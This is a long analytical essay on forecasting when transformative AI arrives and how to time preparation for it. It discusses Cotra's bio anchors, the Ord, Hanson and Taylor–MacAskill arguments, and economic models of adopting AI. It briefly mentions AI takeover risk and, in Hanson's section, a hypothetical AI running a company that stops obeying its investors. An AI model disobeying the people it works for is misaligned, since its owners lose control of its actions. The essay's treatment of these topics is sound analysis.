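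Forecasts of other kinds of progress have often been too optimistic. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. This could mean that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects elsewhere lag. Prieto was cautious about that reading, partly because some questions concerned supercomputers that were not used much for AI.

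More recent forecasts also erred in both directions. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the graded forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The forecasters' median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, so a group with short timelines wasn't obviously expecting too much progress in 2025.

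Forecast arrival dates have also moved in both directions. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system moved from 2040 in October 2022 to 2032, then slipped by two months. By moving the date later, forecasters admitted that they had expected too much, but the slip is small compared with the earlier eight-year shift, and neither change shows when AI will arrive.

### Cotra's biological anchors

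In 2020 Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI might arrive. It was the report whose median Humbali defended in Yudkowsky's dialogue, and it is the most informative case because she published her assumptions. Her method had three steps:

1. Estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons with biology, such as the computation a brain performs or the amount evolution needed to produce one. Take a weighted average of these "anchors".
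2. Estimate how fast "effective compute" will grow. This is the computing power that a developer can afford, multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use it.
3. Find when effective compute reaches the required amount.

The report gave about a 10% chance by 2032 and 50% by 2052. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) says these results were close to her overall view at the time.

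The second step went wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses John Crox's comparison of Cotra's assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. She was fairly close on spending and on the price of computing. Roughly three-quarters of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she had assumed.

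Her main source for that input was a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. She worried that progress on such a narrow task would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so she assumed a halving time of two to three and a half years. The later estimate implies a halving time of about seven and a half months. The study's figure was already too long, and her correction increased the error. She had said that she knew least about this part of the model, and that some readers would want to adjust it the other way.

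Crox also put the new figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research. That model's median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

This doesn't prove that 2052 was wrong. We can measure the growth rate, but we still don't know how much effective compute transformative AI needs, or whether compute alone will be sufficient. Karnofsky pointed out on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI could take much longer than the model implied if good training data for some crucial tasks is hard to get, or arrive much sooner if there is a breakthrough in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten calls Cotra's date about twenty years too late by comparing it with other forecasts.

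### Would wider inputs have helped?

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, criticised the report in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), before most of this evidence was available. He argued that it was overconfident because it treated important inputs, including the rate of algorithmic progress, as single values. He would have given each a distribution that could change over time.

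A rough calculation shows how large this effect could have been. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, it takes 1.8 years to grow tenfold. At 10.7 times a year, it takes just under one year, which divides the wait for any required amount by 1.85. A log-normal distribution of waiting times from 2020, fitted to Cotra's 10% date and median, has a σ of 0.77. The table divides or multiplies every waiting time by 1.85. The last row gives a 50% chance to Cotra's assumed pace and 25% each to the faster and slower paces.

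| Growth in effective compute | Median | Arrival by 2030 | Arrival by 2040 | Arrival after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra assumed | 2052 | 6% | 27% | 12% |
| 1.85 times the pace | 2037 | 24% | 58% | 2% |
| 1/1.85 of the pace | 2079 | 1% | 8% | 35% |
| Uncertain between the three | 2052 | 9% | 30% | 15% |

Admitting uncertainty about the growth rate raises the chance of arrival by 2030 from 6% to 9%, so Hobbhahn was right that fixed inputs made the early tail too thin. It also raises the chance of arrival after 2100. (The log-normal curve understates Cotra's own late tail, which was above 20%.) But admitting uncertainty doesn't move the median, so it would not by itself have produced one near 2030. Learning the true growth rate would have raised the chance of arrival by 2030 much more, from 6% to 24%.

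Hobbhahn called for wider input ranges and also changed several inputs. His best-guess version of the model had a median of 2036. His personal forecast was wider and later, with a median of 2041, because he allowed for wars, pandemics and other disruptions that the model left out. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier, and he gave "substantial" probability to AI being able to automate most jobs before 2026, which did not happen. His only input change that favoured later dates was to assume slower hardware progress than Cotra had, and he later decided that this was probably wrong.

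Other people put different numbers into the same model, which moved the date by decades in either direction. When the Forecasting Research Institute used its superforecasters' estimates for some of the inputs but kept Cotra's computing requirement, the median was around 2080.

### Whether to correct for the errors

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of transformative AI, because it hasn't arrived. The forecasts that have already failed were necessarily too early, and many came from a small group of researchers using methods no longer in use. Forecasts about technology more broadly can't make up for this, because Muehlhauser found most of them too vague to score.

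Recent forecasts of AI's performance on tests give some support for moving dates earlier. The errors of 2021 and 2022 were large, and Cotra's most important input erred in the same direction. But the bias on benchmarks had mostly disappeared from Steinhardt's forecasts a year later and from the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2025. AI can also do better than expected on tests without transforming the economy sooner than expected. It would be reasonable to give more weight to early arrival than forecasters did in 2020, but most of them have already moved their dates much earlier, so correcting today's forecasts by the same amount would count the old errors twice.

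Alexander warns that people on both sides tend to see bias only in the other side's forecasts. The forecasters he knows already think hard about their biases and adjust for them, so an outsider who adds ten years for hype, or subtracts ten for conservatism, may be replacing a considered guess with a quick one. In 2023 he kept the range that forecasts then suggested, 10 to 40 years, while allowing for large errors in either direction. The current Metaculus median is just before the start of that range.

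Corrections to forecasts have worked better when they concerned a particular method or measurement. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the techniques AI researchers were using couldn't produce human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. His argument was a good reason in 1965 to forecast later dates, but it was about the programs of the 1960s and doesn't apply to a neural network trained in 2026.

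## How to divide effort when arrival could be soon or late

A government that can't tell whether today's AI forecasts are too early or too late still has to decide when to start preparing. That decision depends on how the chance of arrival is spread over the years, how long the preparation takes to become useful, and how much worse things would go without it. The median forecast date is therefore a poor guide to when to start.

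### Starting now or in ten years

A country might need five years for a preparation such as training enough inspectors to check the most advanced AI systems. Under the wide forecast from earlier, with a median of 25 years and a σ of 1.2, if the country starts now, there is a 9% chance that transformative AI arrives before the inspectors are ready. If it starts in ten years, they will be ready in year 15, and the chance that AI arrives first is 34%.

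Waiting adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of being unprepared. A planner who looked only at the median arrival date, year 25, would miss this because a preparation finished in year 15 would seem to leave ten years to spare.

To decide whether that is worth paying for, let F(t) be the chance of arrival within t years, L the lead time and D the delay. Starting now is better when:

extra cost of starting now < [F(L + D) − F(L)] × loss from being unprepared

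If AI would do $10 billion of damage to an unprepared country and none to a prepared one, starting to prepare now rather than in ten years is worth about $2.5 billion. The country should start now if that costs $1 billion more, and wait if it costs $3 billion more. The extra cost includes the interest it could have earned on the money and any work it later has to redo.

The table gives the same calculation for other forecasts. The last column shows the largest extra cost worth paying to start now, as a share of the loss.

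| Forecast | AI arrives first if work starts now | AI arrives first if work starts in ten years | Largest extra cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 2 years, σ = 0.5 | 97% | Nearly 100% | 3% |
| Median 4 years, σ = 0.5 | 67% | Over 99% | 32% |
| Median 25 years, σ = 1.2 | 9% | 34% | 25% |
| Median 25 years, σ = 0.5 | Under 0.1% | 15% | 15% |
| Median 75 years, σ = 0.5 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

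The two forecasts with a 25-year median lead to different answers because the wider one puts more probability on years 5 to 15, the only years in which starting now makes a difference. Starting now doesn't help if AI arrives in year 3, because neither plan is ready by then, or in year 40, because both are.

Preparation that takes five years is worth little to someone who is confident that AI will arrive in about two years, and almost nothing to someone who is confident that it is 75 years away. For someone whose median estimate is four years, the preparation has a one in three chance of being ready in time. That can justify quite a lot of effort, even though the preparation would probably come too late.

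### When waiting is better

If the country starts now, it has a 91% chance of being ready in time, against 66% if it waits. It should still wait, even if both options cost the same, if preparations begun today would prevent less than about 73% of the damage that later ones would, assuming each is ready in time. That could easily be true of preparations that depend on the design of AI systems nobody has built yet.

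A reliable warning would also favour waiting. If the country always had five years' notice, it could start when the warning came and lose nothing. If it had that much notice in only half of the cases where AI arrives between years 5 and 15, the largest extra cost worth paying would fall from 25% of the loss to about 12%. The disagreement between Katja Grace and Eliezer Yudkowsky about warning signs therefore affects the decision whether to wait.

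A longer lead time doesn't always make an early start more urgent. With the wide 25-year forecast and a preparation that takes twenty years, AI arrives first 43% of the time if the country starts now and 56% of the time if it waits ten years. Starting now therefore avoids an expected 13% of the loss, about half as much as for the five-year preparation, because AI so often arrives first either way.

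Waiting one year before starting the five-year preparation adds less than three percentage points to the risk, so it makes sense to take a year to plan properly. But a government can use the same reasoning to wait again the next year, and ten such delays add the full 25 points, even though each one adds little.

### Ord's planning advice

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to choose whichever credible date is most convenient because experts are unsure. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, since the experts also find that outcome credible. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. Ord thinks it probably won't until transformative AI is upon us, when there will be time for only the crudest responses.

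To show the danger of planning around one date, he takes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts and splits its probability among US presidential terms.

| When it arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong almost two times in three. She would have no protection if AI came before 2029, and she would have given up everything that eight or more extra years would allow.

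Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this hedging. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk instead neglect plans for late arrival.

Plans for a late arrival have to work in a different world. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the US president and the leading AI companies will probably be the same as now. By 2035, a financial bust might have wiped out today's leading companies, and China would have had 13 years from the start of US export controls to build its own chip industry. Ord therefore favours work that isn't tailored to the present situation. He also advises people not to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs AI companies and governments, and not to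 say things that will damage their own credibility if AI takes longer.

Ord wants people to keep starting projects that need five or more years to pay off, such as a PhD, a new research field or a large organisation. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" that Ord had never heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners.

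After publishing *The Precipice*, about threats to humanity's future, Toby Ord thought there wasn't time to write another book. A book needs about five years to have much effect, counting the writing, the publisher's schedule and the time it takes to find readers. But on his forecast there is only about a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, so that risk reduces a new book's expected value by only about 20%. He now thinks he gave too much weight to the risk of being too late.

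The same method shows that, on Ord's distribution, a five-year project has to be at least 1.25 times as valuable as one that has immediate results to be worth choosing. A ten-year project has to be about 1.75 times as valuable, if his distribution is roughly log-normal before its median. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

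Someone with Kokotajlo's distribution would reach a different conclusion about the book. His median was four years away, so more than half of the book's expected value would be lost. So Ord's advice to keep long projects depends on his own forecast as well as the general point about uncertainty.

### The case for concentrating on early arrival

One commenter on Ord's essay agrees that everyone should have a wide distribution over AI timelines but thinks most people should still focus on short ones. They give a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. They also argue that effort achieves more if AI is near, because fewer people are working on the problem, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that looks like today's.

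The commenter's other argument is that work aimed at early arrival will probably remain useful, and do little harm, if AI comes late. They think work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. For example, a technique for catching deceptive AI systems next year may well help in 2040, but a student recruited to start a PhD in 2030 can't help in 2028.

How much transfer this argument needs depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose that work aimed at the next five years is worth 1 if AI arrives in that time and t if it arrives later. Work aimed at later arrival is worth 1 if AI arrives later, but only 0.1 if it arrives within five years. With the commenter's 50% chance of arrival within five years, focusing on early arrival is better whenever t is above 0.1. With Ord's 20%, t has to be above about 0.78. The two forecasts refer to somewhat different milestones, but the comparison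 shows that people can agree about how well work transfers and still disagree about what to do.

Some work for early arrival could also do harm if AI comes late. Another reader of Ord's essay objected that AI companies justify advancing the technology by saying it is coming soon anyway and careful people should be at the front. If acting on that reasoning brings AI closer, t could be negative for the companies' work.

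Long projects may be easier to hand over to AI than the commenter expects, though. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could give an unfinished research programme to AI systems that can continue it. Without that unfinished work, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. This could preserve some of the value of a research agenda that AI overtakes, but it does much less for a half-trained civil servant or a half-built institution.

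### A master's degree under four assumptions

Advice about short timelines often depends on how much more a person can achieve if AI arrives early, which people in this debate call leverage. *Timelines to what?*, from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses a career example to show how much this matters.

Suppose someone can start a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference after that. Her best choice changes as she adds more detail:

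1. If she assumes that transformative AI will arrive at its median date, the end of 2033, she has seven years of work without the degree or five with it. Since 5 × 1.4 = 7, the two choices tie.
2. If she uses a whole distribution of arrival dates, the degree is very slightly better, because she might have many more years in which to use it.
3. If she asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, the degree does better still. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has endorsed a rough split that puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. By studying, she misses the first 15% but gains 40% of 45%, which is 18%.
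4. If she also counts work before 2029 as three times as valuable as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 as a third as valuable, the weights become 44% before 2029, 43% from 2029 to 2036 and 13% later. By studying she now misses 44% and gains only 17%, so she should take the job.

The result depends on the multiplier of three in the last step. Without it, she gains 18 and loses 15, so the degree is no longer worthwhile if work before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as valuable as work in the following eight years. Coefficient Giving took its multipliers from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and warns that they may be "totally wrong". A multiplier above 1.2 seems quite likely, but her choice still depends mostly on a guess about leverage, which more careful forecasting of the arrival date wouldn't remove.

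### Whether early arrival offers more leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, challenges that guess. It compares three dates by which AI research and development might be fully automated, the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and sets aside how likely each one is. It also separates two ways of doing good:

- reducing the risk of an AI takeover, which is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover;
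- making the future better if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing a coup that uses AI, which is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

Taylor and MacAskill think that, even if we avoid takeover, how well the future goes would depend on whether AI research is automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, whereas the usual argument for the leverage of short timelines considers only the reduction in risk. They both rated 2035 best. If AI research is automated by 2027, progress afterwards is likely to be very fast, and a tiny group could seize power. If it takes until 2045, authoritarian countries, above all China, are more likely to control the result.

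Taylor and MacAskill each estimate how good the future would be if AI arrived in 2027 or 2035, based on the chance of getting past several dangers in turn, such as extreme concentration of power, war and engineered pandemics. On a scale where 1 is nearly the best possible future, Taylor's estimates come to 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill's come to 0.044 and 0.068. Their values differ by a factor of four to five, but both rate 2035 higher, Taylor by 29% and MacAskill by 54%. So someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on 2027 only if she could cut it there by at least about 1.3 points on Taylor's estimates, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

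They think experienced researchers and policy workers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because new projects need time to hire and train people, which makes it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027. With a later arrival date, money could also pay for large numbers of AI workers to do safety research before AI becomes too powerful to control.

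Waiting also gives a movement time to grow. Taylor and MacAskill report that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other funders would probably be spending far more on the problem by then, so each extra dollar would achieve less.

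People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover may have reason to focus on the case where AI arrives in 2045, because takeover seems more likely to be avoided if AI comes later. The commenter who favours short timelines finds this the most appealing counterargument but isn't convinced.

The numbers are very rough. Taylor and MacAskill call several of them "illegible guesses" and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the shortest timeline look best. They had expected the longest one to look best. Their argument better supports doubting that early arrival always deserves extra weight than concentrating effort on 2035.

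### Models of effort over time

Researchers were already working on this problem when most of them expected AI to be decades away. In July 2014, Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* which kinds of work are better done early. Existential risks are threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future.

Ord's main reason for delaying work was "nearsightedness". The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help, so early research may address the wrong problem. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But some work gains value from an early start. Changing a movement's direction helps more the sooner it happens, new skills last for years, and an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to go through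 many stages in order, so extra staff can't make up for a late start.

Around 2014, surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. Ord therefore recommended spending about a decade building up people, money and knowledge, and doing most of the technical research afterwards. That decade ended in 2024, so by his reasoning much of the effort should already have moved to technical research, and even more if his current median estimate of 2038 is about right.

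Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added uncertainty about dates. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later"). He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done on it. Going from 10 to 20 researchers then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher adds ten times as much to that chance in a field of 10 as in a field of 100. If AI comes soon, people will have done less safety work by then, so each extra bit of work raises the chance of success more.

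In his first model, the value of soon work divided by the value of later work is:

(pₛ ÷ pₗ) × (nₛ ÷ nₗ) × (rₗ ÷ rₛ)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work that people will have done on it by the time AI arrives. The subscripts stand for soon and later. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the median guesses gave:

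0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So although AI was thought to be far less likely to come soon, extra work on that case looked about three times as valuable.

His second model assumes that work today attracts more work tomorrow, so that a 1% boost to a field lasts. What matters then is h, the amount of work people have already done on each case:

(pₛ ÷ pₗ) × (hₗ ÷ hₛ) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

By this measure, later work was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. He tentatively concluded that people should put more effort into the case where AI arrives soon. His colleagues' guesses for rₗ ÷ rₛ ranged from 1.4 to 30, and that range alone moves the first result from about 0.5 to 10.

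The probabilities have changed since then. The wide 25-year forecast gives a 43% chance of arrival within 20 years and a 38% chance in the following 50, a ratio of 1.1 instead of 0.22. With the other guesses unchanged, work on early arrival now comes out ahead by about 17 to 1 in the first model and by more than 3 to 1 in the second. But the other guesses have probably changed too. If people have now done three times as much work on early arrival as on late arrival, work on late arrival comes out ahead again in the second model, by more than 2 to 1. Ord's suspicion that people neglect late arrival could therefore be right even if early arrival is much more likely than it seemed in 2015.

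Funders face a similar choice between spending money and saving it. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who can pay for research, pay for influence over AI developers, or invest the money. In the model, the first and last dollars spent do little to raise the chance that AGI goes well, while those in between do a lot. Across median arrival dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, the funder did best in most cases by spending between 5% and 35% of its money each year during the 2020s. Actual funders were spending at most 3%.

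If the funder would learn only six months or a year ahead that AGI was coming, the model's recommended spending before the warning rose, because a warning that short comes too late to replace years of research.

Cook and Corlouer also looked for cases in which a funder with a median forecast of 2030 should save for a late arrival it considers unlikely, and found only a few. In one, success is very unlikely without decades of preparation, other disasters are unlikely in the meantime, and influence over AI developers either stays cheap or doesn't matter much. Anyone who thinks AI will probably arrive soon but that only a late arrival offers any hope has to defend all of these conditions.

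Their results depend on guessed inputs, including that the community's capital was growing by 20% a year and that this growth would slow to 8.5% over the next decade. They published in October 2022 and named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders, but FTX went bankrupt the following month.

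## What it costs to prepare too early

Preparing for transformative AI now takes money and sacrifices, whether it arrives in 2030 or 2080. If it arrives late, some of the money will have gone to the wrong problem, and some people will have given up things they could have kept. A person can therefore argue for waiting without claiming to know when AI will arrive.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years that people worried about AI risk are starting too soon. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he notes that with earlier broad technologies, such as energy and transport, many competing suppliers sold similar products that improved gradually, and people mostly dealt with problems as they appeared. If AI develops in the same way, a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers would soon notice and replace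 it. An AI running a whole company might stop obeying the investors, but human managers sometimes do that too, and owners already have ways of handling it. Hanson would rely on liability insurance to deal with harm to bystanders.

Robin Hanson's main reason for waiting is that later workers will be able to study the actual systems. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he compares this with nuclear power, where engineers go through a plant's design and ask what would happen if a pipe burst or a strut broke. Most of the failures they study never occur. Hanson doesn't object to anticipating problems this way, but it requires a detailed design, and in 2019 nobody had one for advanced AI.

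Later workers also know more in general. Hanson imagines people in the year 1000 trying to solve nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They couldn't have done anything useful, and founding a research field on nuclear war would have been silly. He thinks people should build a field only shortly before they need it.

People who prepare later will also have more money. At 5% a year above inflation, an investment grows 2.7-fold in 20 years and about 130-fold in a century, but only by 22% in four years. This is a strong reason to wait for someone who expects AI in a century or more, as Hanson did in 2019, but a weak one for someone who expects it by 2030. Because the strength of this reason depends on a forecast, doubt about forecasts can't support it alone.

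Hanson would keep some early work going. He thinks a few people should always be asking whether it is time to start, and that ten or a hundred would probably be enough. He also suggests tracking AI progress, for instance with a list of problems that AI can't yet handle, so that people know when to begin serious work.

### What people have lost by acting early

Hanson's example of early research is decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He says people worried about AI pushed the subject in new directions, and that this may have been worth doing for its own sake but not for any help it gave with AI. Much of that work concerned idealised agents that follow an explicit rule for choosing. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that developers first train to predict text. Toby Ord notes in his Forethought essay that neither large language models nor the transformer,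 the network design behind them, existed nine years earlier. Some of the older ideas may still be useful, but nobody could have tested them on today's systems.

Lawmakers have had the same problem. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) notes that the proposal applied different rules to an AI system depending on whether its intended use was "high risk", such as running critical infrastructure or managing workers. But a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models before the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

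The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a new law moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies that had prepared for the first deadline had paid for that work 16 months early. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. Work on those standards had arguably started too late, so the delay isn't just evidence that the EU acted too soon.

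Rules can also delay benefits, even before they take effect. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of liability law. The losses could be much larger for AI. *When Technology Goes Bad* describes a scenario by the economist Charles Jones in which AI raises growth in income per person from 2% to 10% a year. A one-year delay would then leave people about 7% poorer in every later year than without it. The scenario also includes a 1% annual risk that AI kills everyone. If people valued each doubling of income equally, they would accept that risk for 40 years, which adds up to a one in three chance of extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman note that this result depends heavily on how much people dislike risk.

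People who warn early can lose credibility when a year they have named passes without incident. Ord expects this to happen in 2027, because many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction rather than an illustration. Hanson compares AI warnings to fifty years of enthusiasts saying that the time for space colonisation has come. He worries that when AI does become dangerous, the public will have learned to ignore the people who say so. People who say only that something *could* happen by a given year keep their credibility if it doesn't.

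Careful wording only partly protects a forecaster's credibility. Someone who correctly gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years has an 80% chance of looking wrong to many people. Sceptics take a similar risk. If they promise that AI is fifty years away and it arrives in ten, people will find it hard to trust them on anything else.

Individuals can also lose by preparing too early. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close. He now considers the book one of the best things he has done, and people working on the largest risks tell him that it inspired them to start. The loss is easier to calculate for savings. Someone who spends $5,000 a year for ten years instead of investing it at 5% above inflation will have about $167,000 less thirty years from now. If she saves the money and AI makes everyone rich in the meantime, she loses only the enjoyment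 of spending $50,000.

### Option value

Economists call the gain from being able to decide after learning more "option value". Suppose a rule costs an unrecoverable $3 billion to introduce. It would prevent $10 billion of damage if it suits the AI that people eventually build, and none if it doesn't. A regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that it will, and she will know in three years.

- If she introduces it now, she gains $1 billion on average, because 40% of $10 billion is $4 billion and the rule costs $3 billion.
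- If she waits, she introduces it only if it suits. She then gains $7 billion with a 40% chance, or $2.8 billion on average.

The option to wait is therefore worth $1.8 billion, because in 60% of cases she avoids wasting $3 billion. This assumes that the damage can't happen during the three years. If it has a chance q of happening before she decides, the expected value of waiting is only (1 − q) × $2.8 billion, and she should act now if q is above about 64%.

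A regulator can use the same reasoning to justify slowing the technology down. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) argues for restraint on the grounds that, if society can't withdraw AI once people depend on it, holding back now preserves the option of stopping later. Option value is a reason to delay whichever step is harder to undo, which could be restricting AI or releasing it.

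### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Hanson's example of the year 1000 illustrates the first half of the dilemma, and Gans's example of nuclear reactors illustrates the second. Military needs shaped early reactor designs, and the industry then kept those designs even though others might have been safer or more efficient. Similarly, AI developers may concentrate on one kind of system, and switching to another may be nearly impossible by the time its harms appear. Gans suggests funding research on neglected alternatives. If AI comes late, some of that money will have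 gone to systems nobody needed, but this approach won't have required anyone to stop using the popular ones.

### Economic models of adopting AI

Hanson would delay the preparations, whereas "waiting" in most economic models means delaying the technology itself.

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. There is some chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm shows itself at a random time, the damage grows with the technology's power, and some industries can't switch back. People learn simply by waiting, so every quiet year makes them more optimistic:

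odds of harm after t years = starting odds × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the yearly rate at which harm would appear if the technology were harmful. The paper's example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful and sets λ at 0.05. After 20 years without visible harm, that chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

In the example, the best plan for a technology that raises growth by 0.6 percentage points is to let the safest industries adopt it first and to reach full adoption after about 40 years. If the technology raises growth by 1.8 points, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology does more damage and a short delay matters less to such a fast-growing economy. Left to themselves, companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

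These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, adoption falls towards zero as the technology's growth rate approaches the rate at which people discount the future, and these rates are 3.8% and 4% in the 60-year case. When the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption. Years without harm would also be weaker evidence of safety than the model implies if the danger appeared only once AI became much more capable.

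Gans instead assumes that people discover AI's harms only by using it, and that they are more likely to discover them the more they use it. Suppose AI brings $10 billion of benefits in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also does $35 billion of damage in each. Using AI in the first period then loses $0.5 billion on average. But if everyone uses it, they learn for certain whether it is harmful and can stop if it is. With the second period discounted by 10%, their average gain there is 0.9 × 70% × $10 billion, or $6.3 billion. This exceeds the first-period loss, so they should adopt AI at once.

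If nobody can stop using AI once they have started, full adoption in the same example loses about $1 billion on average. A large trial, using AI in a little under half of the possible places, gains about $1 billion because it gives people a fair chance of discovering the harm while limiting how much AI use they are stuck with.

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about whether AI's dangers become known with time or through use. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for products such as drugs, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product, as students do when they get a chatbot. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that people might learn more by trying AI in a few industries first.

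Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning and assume that nobody can reverse the technology's spread and that the company in charge may care too little about harm to others. The best policy in their model is a limit on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. This policy guarantees society the best worst-case result, whatever the company privately learns. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) explains why a tax alone may not be enough. Even when taxed, a company could keep becoming just optimistic enough to continue when the public, with the same information, would want it to stop.

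### Whether the warning comes in time

Waiting for a warning is safe only if the warning comes early enough to finish preparing. Hanson accepts this, since he says people should build a field when the time left is roughly the time it takes to build one. In 2019, he thought AI was much further away than that.

The field of AI governance took about ten years to build, but the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI has fallen to about five. If that forecast is right, someone who waited for it before starting to build the field would have about half the time she needed. If AGI is still decades away, she will have lost little by waiting.

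Hanson also concedes that if AI could appear all at once, and the average wait were two centuries, there would be a 0.5% chance of it arriving next year, which he calls "pretty high" and a reason to do something. He rejects this case because innovation usually consists of many small steps. If AI needs a long series of them, he expects it to take about the average time, perhaps 10% more or less. But that narrow range of 180 to 220 years leaves no chance of AI arriving this century, and a person who distrusts long-range forecasts shouldn't be that sure of how much work remains.

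Some preparations might also take too long even with a good warning. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan (not the Gans above) models the period between the first fully automated AI programmers and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Gan assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and that competition with a rival allows 12 months of delay, which gives a company 30 months at most. In the model, safety research has to cut the final system's danger 57-fold to bring it under a monthly limit. That takes about 17 months even with all of the company's computing power, and it would take more than 34 if safety research were half as productive.

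These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Still, they show how early research could matter. If it had already achieved two of the halvings, the company would need about six fewer months.

### Sorting preparations by what a late arrival would waste

The case for waiting is much stronger for some preparations than for others, because their costs differ so much. Employing a hundred researchers at $200,000 each costs $20 million a year. In Gan's model, one way of slowing development cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The leading AI companies earn about $100 billion a year, so a 13% loss would be $13 billion a year, or 650 times the cost of the researchers. This comparison is crude, but a more careful one would be very unlikely to show similar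 costs.

The table puts the preparations that waste least at the top.

| Preparation | What people lose if AI comes decades later |
|---|---|
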